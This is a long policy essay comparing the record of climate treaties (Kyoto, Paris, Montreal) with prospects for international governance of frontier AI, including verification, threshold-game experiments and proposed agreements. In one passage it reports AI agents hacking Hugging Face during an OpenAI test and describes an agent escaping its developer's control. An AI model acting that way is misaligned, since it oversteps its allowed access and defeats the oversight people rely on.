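A rise in emissions does not prove that the treaties failed. If emissions rose by 52 percent with the treaties but would have risen by 80 percent (an invented figure) without them, the treaties did a lot of good even though the problem got worse. Nobody can observe how much emissions would have risen without the treaties, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing countries that took on duties with similar countries that did not.

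*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, although nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and had to use the protocol's trading mechanisms. Together the 36 beat their targets by a wide margin, but most of that margin came from former communist countries, whose heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s, before the protocol existed. Canada, which was on course to fall far short of its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

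Compliance is therefore weak evidence of effect, and the studies that try to measure effect disagree. All of them have to deal with the fact that governments already planning to cut emissions were the most likely to accept a target. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, needed a factor that predicted whether a country ratified Kyoto but had no connection with its emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, reasoning that governments keen on one multilateral project tend to be keen on others. From data on 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, they estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in the committed countries by about 7 percent. The carbon footprint of those countries, which includes emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. On this evidence, Kyoto moved some emissions abroad without reducing the world's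 total.

Almer and Winkler (2017) were more pessimistic in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. They compared each major emitter that had a Kyoto target with a weighted mix of countries without targets, chosen so that the mix's earlier emissions matched the emitter's. If Kyoto worked, the emitter's emissions should have fallen below the mix's after the country took on its target. They found very little evidence that this happened.

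Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used a related method but estimated the effect for the ratifying countries as a group, and found emissions about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the protocol. The results differ partly because an effect of a few percent is easy to miss in a single country, where a cold winter or a recession can hide it, and easier to detect in an average over many. Maamoun's result also doesn't settle the question of imports, because it covers only emissions within the ratifying countries.

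Even the favourable estimate is small on a global scale. The countries with targets, excluding the United States, produced a little over a quarter of the world's fossil emissions in the mid-2000s, so 7 percent of their emissions was about 0.6 billion tonnes a year. World emissions were then growing by about 1 billion tonnes a year.

It is too early for comparable studies of the Paris Agreement, and they will be difficult because almost every country joined, leaving few for comparison. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reports that UNEP called the agreement's role in lowering the warming projections "pivotal", but UNEP is a UN body judging a UN treaty. Cheap solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars would have lowered the projections somewhat even without the agreement. The Global Carbon Project calculates that these technologies now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and that half of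 the emissions they avoid are in China. Chinese industrial policy probably contributed more to that than the agreement did, though the agreement may have helped assure manufacturers of a market.

The evidence that national climate laws work is better. *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and links their laws to about 5.9 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2016 alone, more than the United States emitted that year. Some of those laws carry out treaty promises, and governments would have passed others without any treaty. No one has convincingly separated the two, so the treaties' contribution could be large or very small.

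### Treaties in general

Climate treaties are weak, but so are treaties in many other fields. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and statistically combined the results of the 82 stronger studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed any potential to make those treaties more effective.

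The average covers very different treaties, and a study may find no effect because it had too little data to detect one. The review cannot show that every environmental treaty fails, and the ozone treaty is the obvious exception. But a lawyer who proposes a new treaty outside trade and finance, without enforcement, should be ready to explain why it would do better.

The label gets more support from the review's finding that, where treaties worked, they seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes. A phrase in a preamble could plausibly contribute to that change, but it cannot provide enforcement.

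### The ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, compared with 1990 levels. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol has also done more for the climate than Kyoto did, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The 2010 edition of the assessment estimated that the protocol was avoiding emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly five times the annual reduction that Kyoto's first targets required.

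| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| States recognise a common concern | No such phrase in the treaties | 1988 |
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits agreed | 1987 | 1997 |
| Binding limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Binding limits on developing countries | From 1999 | None |

Here too, emissions may have fallen for reasons other than the treaty. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists Murdoch and Sandler studied the cuts in CFC emissions that 61 countries made in the late 1980s, before the Montreal Protocol required much of them. They concluded that the cuts looked more like what each country would have chosen for itself than the result of cooperation. That is a reasonable explanation for the first few years, but it is much less persuasive for the complete phase-out that followed, especially in poorer countries, which had little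 reason of their own to give up a cheap and useful chemical.

Four common explanations for the protocol's success reinforce each other. First, a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so regulators knew whom to watch. Second, substitutes were within reach and the large producers expected to sell them, so DuPont came to support international controls that it had earlier resisted. Third, the protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Fourth, the protocol's fund led China and India to join.

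Cost probably explains the most. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares official and academic estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. The Montreal Protocol's benefits came to about $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and its costs to $21 billion. The benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if the United States had acted alone. For Kyoto, the estimate was $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. Economists now put the damage from warming much higher and the price of clean energy much lower, but the Kyoto figures are close to what American politicians believed when they rejected the protocol.

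The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell within about a year. The parties could respond because a few monitoring stations can detect CFC-11 in the air and because nobody had a legitimate reason to produce it. Carbon dioxide is just as easy to measure, but it comes from almost every activity in every country.

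### How much of this belongs to the label

On a crude count, the label appears useless or even harmful. The most successful environmental treaty does not contain it. The climate treaties do, and so does the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose parties set 20 targets for 2020. A UN review found that the world had fully met none of them.

Three cases are too few to support that conclusion, and they are not a fair sample, because states call a problem a common concern when it is large, involves every country and has no cheap solution. Such problems are harder to solve whatever they are called. When governments adopted the label for climate change in 1988, there was also no climate treaty for it to weaken or replace.

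Most of climate law's weak record has causes other than the label. The first is the cost of replacing fossil fuels, which supplied most of the world's energy in 1992 and still do. Another is the design of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of a group of countries whose share of the total was shrinking, set no limits for China and India, and allowed Canada to withdraw. The label required none of these choices. They were shaped more by how the convention divides duties between richer and poorer states, which a separate principle governs.

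Domestic politics, above all American politics, also influenced the design. On the last afternoon of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that "should" had become "shall" in the provision that developed countries lead by setting targets for their whole economies. A binding "shall" might have obliged President Obama to send the agreement to the Senate, which would have rejected it. The secretariat announced a correction restoring "should", and the conference adopted the text. Diplomats concentrated on the wording that would bind their governments, and no delegation needed to fight over the preamble's description of climate change as a common concern of humankind.

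The label helped start the treaty process, since the 1988 resolution prompted a review of legal options two years before the Assembly opened negotiations. Scientists' warnings and a hot, dry American summer also added to the pressure for a treaty, so the convention would probably have come without the label, perhaps a little later. It is hard to find a decision on emissions after 1992 that the label changed.

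### Courts and late returns

Defenders of the label can reply that it is too early to judge it. Courts work slowly and have only recently begun to use what states accepted in 1988. On this view, the lawsuits of the past decade and the 2025 climate opinion are delayed results of that acceptance.

The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics counted almost 3,000 climate cases worldwide by the end of 2024, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States. A few of the cases changed policy. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic and a mild winter. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions reduction to later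 generations. Within months the parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent and brought climate neutrality forward by five years, to 2045. Other victories did not last. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45 percent, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

The label played little part in these rulings. The Dutch judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the German judges relied on their own constitution. Both needed the climate treaties and government-approved scientific reports to decide how much climate action was enough. The label was more visible in the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 ruling, where the judges gave it as one reason for letting associations sue on behalf of others.

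The 2025 opinion is the better example of the label bringing a late benefit. It came 37 years after the Assembly's resolution, and the label helped the Court decide who may complain of a breach. That is of some use to a small island state that wants to bring a claim, but the emissions of those 37 years are already in the atmosphere. There is no sign yet that the opinion has lowered anyone's emissions, and it has clearly not prompted a rush of more ambitious pledges, since UNEP's estimate for pledges is now worse than the one it published a few months after the opinion.

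### Whether the opinion will chill diplomacy

Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, American lawyers who worked on the climate treaties at the State Department, worry that the opinion may chill diplomacy.

Governments have accepted much climate text on the understanding that it was political. For example, summits after Paris adopted decisions that put more weight on 1.5°C than the Paris Agreement does, and the Court used those decisions to conclude that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary agreed goal. A delegation that accepted a hopeful sentence in Glasgow in 2021 to avoid a quarrel has now seen judges rely on it. Next time, its lawyers may insist on removing the sentence. Because summits decide by consensus, a few such delegations could weaken the text for everyone.

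Small island states expect the opposite. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that their alliance promised to carry the opinion into "every negotiation, every courtroom". Being able to say that its demands are already law helps a state with few other means of pressure. The opinion also makes silence less useful as a defence, because a government that blocks a decision still has its duties under customary law.

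Only two climate summits have taken place since the opinion, which is too few to settle the matter. The second went badly, and *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports that it produced few meaningful commitments. But the statement blames rich countries' reluctance to pay and oil producers' resistance to moving away from fossil fuels, and both disputes are decades older than the opinion. The American exit from the Paris Agreement cannot be a reaction to the opinion either, since President Trump ordered it in January 2025, six months before the judges ruled.

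If diplomacy becomes more guarded, the change may appear first in treaty preambles, because a careful legal adviser will now read the words "common concern of humankind" as closely as the articles.

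## Whether AI would repeat the climate record

Climate law's weak record is a warning for frontier AI only if the two problems are hard for the same reasons. AI is easier to govern in some ways, chiefly because so few countries build it. But compliance is harder to verify, and the technology is more useful to armies and develops much faster.

### Where AI looks easier

Far fewer governments have to agree on AI than on climate, since two countries account for nearly all frontier training. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains why small numbers help. If a disaster can be avoided only when a few large emitters act, each has a selfish reason to act once it is confident that enough others will.

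That advantage may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but there was no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

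Harm from frontier AI would also come sooner, and it could easily fall on the countries that build the AI. Cottier and colleagues point out that climate policy takes a long time to show results and that the damage is uneven. Low-lying islands are highly vulnerable, while some countries at high latitudes may benefit. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control can do damage the same day. This summer, agents hacked Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, during an OpenAI test. Deliberate misuse by a government is the exception, because the government expects the harm to fall on somebody else.

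Judged by cost, modest rules are easier for AI than for climate, but a halt is very hard. Testing a model and reporting incidents cost little compared with training it. Even a halt would let people keep the AI they already use, whereas cutting emissions means replacing power stations and cars. But a halt gives up whatever the next models would have brought, and Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would cost industry and investors money and surrender the American lead. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September that it was "too late to call for a halt", partly because of the financial incentives, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

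### Where AI looks harder

Scientists agree much less about AI than about climate change. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. A government that prefers to wait can cite the 62 percent who did not give odds that high.

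Verification is harder too. A few monitoring stations can detect a banned chemical in the air, but no comparable instrument shows what a data centre is computing. Inspectors can count the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. But a chip count doesn't reveal better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same chips. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), described three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and their supply chain to become less concentrated, so delay could make verification harder still.

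There is also no good substitute for a frontier model, whereas makers of CFCs had replacements to sell and solar panels now compete with coal. Although a company can manage with last year's model for customer service, a government that fears falling behind a rival wants the better model.

The most serious difference between AI and climate change is military value. Cutting emissions rarely makes a country easier to defeat, but limiting AI could, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for an army. The US government says that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both governments honour the agreement, it doesn't limit how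 capable the models become, because it concerns only how armies use AI. States have limited valuable weapons before, including nuclear ones, but this required far more intrusive inspection than any climate treaty does.

### Climate law's calendar

The slow pace of climate law is another reason for pessimism about AI cooperation. The table starts from a hypothetical General Assembly resolution on frontier AI in 2027 and assumes that each later step would take as many years as climate law needed after 1988.

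| Step | Climate | Frontier AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly recognises a common concern | 1988 | 2027 |
| Framework convention | 1992 | 2031 |
| Binding limits agreed | 1997 | 2036 |
| Limits enter into force | 2005 | 2044 |
| Limits start to apply | 2008 | 2047 |
| International Court of Justice gives its opinion | 2025 | 2064 |

Forecasters expect AI to change a great deal before most of those dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts, with medians between 2028 and 2033, for AI that automates AI research. Others expect a longer wait, including the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who gave 2040 as a median for full automation in a debate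 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. Even if Erdil is right, a treaty that moved at the pace of climate law would have agreed limits by 2040, but they would not yet be in force.

Treaties can move faster than that, as the ozone treaties did. Talks between two governments can be even quicker, though it is much easier to arrange a meeting than to agree on a limit. According to Berkowitz, the White House said in September that the new US-China dialogue would meet by November.

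### Two kinds of collective problem

Gradual warming encourages countries to free ride. A country that closes a coal plant pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each country would rather let others close theirs. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because all countries end up worse off when each follows its own interest.

Governments have different incentives when they know what would trigger a catastrophe. Suppose every government knew exactly how much carbon dioxide would trigger a disaster and how much each had to cut to avoid it. If all the others were doing their share, a government that held back would bring the disaster on itself. It would therefore want to cooperate as long as it trusted the others to do the same. This is a coordination game, in which it helps a lot for governments to talk to each other.

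In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the difference with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of three versions. Each player started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips that represented cuts in emissions. A player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. For every chip that anyone in the group bought, all ten players received 5 cents each.

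In the first version nothing else happened, as with gradual warming. In the other two, each player lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. One of these set the danger point at exactly 150 chips. In the other, it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after everyone had played. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

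### One round worked through

The table shows what each player takes home if all ten do the same thing in a game with a danger point.

| What each player buys | Group total | Cost | Bonus | Disaster | Takes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | €0 | €0 | −€15 | €16 |
| 10 cheap chips | 100 | €1 | €5 | −€15 | €20 |
| 10 cheap, 5 expensive (danger point known to be 150) | 150 | €6 | €7.50 | None | €32.50 |
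| 10 cheap, 10 expensive (danger point between 100 and 200) | 200 | €11 | €10 | None | €30 |

When the players know that the danger point is 150, cheating leaves a player worse off. A player who keeps the €5 meant for expensive chips leaves the group at 145, triggers the disaster and takes home €22.25 instead of €32.50.

When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a player can earn more by cheating. Suppose nine players buy all 20 of their chips, while the tenth buys only the 10 cheap ones and keeps the €10 that the expensive ones would cost. The group then has 190 chips and a one in ten chance of disaster. On average the cheat takes home €38 and the others €28. But if every player reasons this way, the group has only 100 chips and disaster is certain. At that level even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns, so the theory predicts that players will buy nothing.

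### What the students did

The students did better than the theory predicted, but mostly not well enough. On average, groups bought 49 chips when there was no danger point, 77 when there was an uncertain one, and 151 when they knew the danger point was 150.

In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They report results from 500 students across five versions of the game, two of which also appear in the first paper.

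| Danger point (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory predicted it would. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1. If the danger point lies within a range ten chips wide, the missing chip adds a 10 percent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to buy it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the added chance is 5 percent and the expected loss is 75 cents, so the player does better to hold back. With these stakes, buying is the better choice only when the range is narrower than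 15.8 chips.

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less. Theory and an earlier experiment by the same two economists suggest it should not change behaviour, as long as everyone knows where the danger point is.

### If AI's danger point is real but unknown

AI looks much more like the bottom row than the top one. Scher and colleagues are as convinced as anyone that a danger point exists, but they write that nobody knows what scale of training would reach it. The students also knew that the odds were equal, and governments have no comparable information. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that all groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold, and that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know even the probabilities.

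Each developer's next model is then like the expensive chip. It is valuable to its owner, and the chance that it will cause the disaster seems small. States would collectively do best to stop early and leave a wide margin, but each would be tempted to let its own companies build one more model.

Warnings would still do some good. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that players with an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players with none. They mostly buy cheap chips, though, which for AI correspond to testing and incident reports. If governments recognise frontier AI risk as a common concern, they should expect roughly that kind of action to follow, rather than a halt, which corresponds to an expensive chip.

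Better science would help only if it greatly narrowed the range in which the danger point could lie. In the experiment, a group that learned the danger point lay between 140 and 160 did no better at avoiding disaster than one that knew only that it was between 135 and 165. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signals of a climate tipping point may be wrong or come too late to act on. Tests of AI models could also give wrong results or reveal a danger too late.

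They advise relying less on the target and more on enforcement. If a player who holds back faces no natural penalty, the other players have to impose one. For AI, states could set a visible limit well short of any plausible danger and agree in advance on what happens to a state that crosses it. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would serve as the known danger point that governments otherwise lack.

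In the games, everyone's chips add up, as emissions do in the atmosphere, so one player's extra chips can make up for another's missing ones. AI is different because a single developer that builds something it can't control could undo the restraint of all the others. That makes each developer's cooperation more valuable and a partial agreement less valuable.

The results are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The players were anonymous students on equal terms who played for real only once, after five practice rounds, and could not punish a cheat or pay a reluctant partner. Governments bargain for years and can do both, which might make them more cooperative than the students. But no student gained from another's loss, whereas an army values an AI model partly because its rival lacks one. The students also knew from the instructions that a danger point existed and what crossing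 it would cost them. Governments don't agree on whether AI has such a point or what would happen if they crossed it.

### Designs that depart from the climate model

People who distrust the climate model have proposed several alternatives. The most restrictive is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that some models released by 2025 had already exceeded, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially rely on physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to monitor them. The agreement would also prohibit research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit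 that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

This agreement does not need the common-concern label, since two governments can make a deal without explaining it to other states. The label also conflicts somewhat with the agreement, because the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs it, and the label would give other states a reason to ask why two governments decide for everyone. Yet the two governments might want the label later. The plan relies on nearly every country joining, with sanctions if necessary, and pressure on a reluctant country looks more legitimate if that country has already accepted that the risk concerns all states.

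It is also unclear how to get China to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to bring about a mutual deal. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which Barrett and Dannenberg praise as enforcement. But the ozone treaty's parties agreed to those restrictions in advance. If the United States imposed trade restrictions alone, China would call them coercion, and the common-concern label would not settle that dispute.

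An agency modelled on nuclear oversight would bring in more states from the start. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a few "red lines", with weaponised and uncontainable AI as the obvious candidates. The model is the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which countries get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and accept checks that they use it for nothing else. But the nuclear precedent was slow. The General Assembly took up atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected a plan for international control of the whole industry, and states did not create the agency until 1957.

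States created the International Atomic Energy Agency without calling anything a common concern, so they could create an AI agency without the label too. The label would fit the bargain behind such an agency, because it gives countries without frontier developers a stake in the rules. It would fit less well with the way nuclear inspection works. Inspectors concentrate on countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency that copied this would inspect nearly every country except the two where the danger is, the United States and China.

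A framework convention with fast protocols stays closest to climate law and tries to fix its timing. Cass-Beggs and three co-authors at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). The convention would contain goals, principles and a regular conference of its parties, and separate protocols would contain the commitments. Negotiators would begin with a protocol on safety, which a core group of states could adopt before everyone else joined. It would sort AI systems by risk:

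- Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules.
- Those with manageable risk would need a licence that met an international standard.
- More dangerous ones could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build the most dangerous ones until researchers had found a way to make them safe enough.

At least one government is interested in this design. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan asked the UN in September to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework. The label would fit naturally in the convention's preamble, although the convention would work without it. The greater risk is that states adopt the convention and then take years over the protocol. They could reduce that risk by negotiating both together and opening them for signature on the same day.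 They should also avoid an entry-into-force rule like Kyoto's, which let one country's hesitation delay the treaty for everyone. But a safety protocol without the United States and China would achieve little, however quickly it took effect.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that overlapping institutions with different members will govern AI, rather than a single body. It says that treaties will be impossible to negotiate for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Small groups can move faster than the whole UN, but they leave gaps, and a dissatisfied country can look for a friendlier forum. The common concern label might be of some use, since the paper calls for countries to agree on shared principles so that the separate bodies do not work against each other.

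### Whether the label would displace action

The label's greatest danger may be that it is so easy to grant. A government under pressure to act on AI could vote for a resolution, announce that it had recognised the gravity of the problem and change nothing at home. Even a sincere government could fail to act, because arguing over the phrase could use up the time its diplomats had for testing rules. The laboratory results support this worry. When uncertainty was widest, players pledged about 16 chips each but bought fewer than 8, and two-thirds said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. The label commits a government to even less than a pledge would, because it contains no number that anyone could later check.

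Climate law could survive a slow start better than AI law could. Governments that did little about emissions in the 1990s could still cut them in the 2020s, though at a higher cost. If the forecasters who expect rapid AI progress are right, states may have only a few years before models are much stronger and chips are harder to track. On this view, even a sincere campaign for the "common concern" label could do harm by sending AI regulation to the slowest forum available.

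Supporters of the label can answer that adding a clause to a preamble takes very little effort. Malta got its climate resolution in under a year. Such a resolution wouldn't stop the United States and China from negotiating separately, or California from enforcing its own law. It could also shorten later treaty negotiations. Governments often write treaties in a hurry after a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl, and they write them faster if they don't first have to argue about whether the subject is a legitimate international concern. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for drafting an agreement that nobody will sign yet.

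The experiments also give this side some support. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did better when players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. But those players had some intention of paying. If the United States and China jointly recognised the risk and announced a testing commitment in the same week, other governments would have reason to believe them. The label alone would be a weak signal, because a government that meant to do nothing could endorse it just as easily.

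In 1988 there was no climate treaty for the label to displace, but AI already has alternatives under discussion, including the framework that Guterres wants within a year. A sponsor could avoid most of the danger of displacing them by putting the label in the preamble of a text that already contains duties and dates, rather than offering it as a separate resolution.
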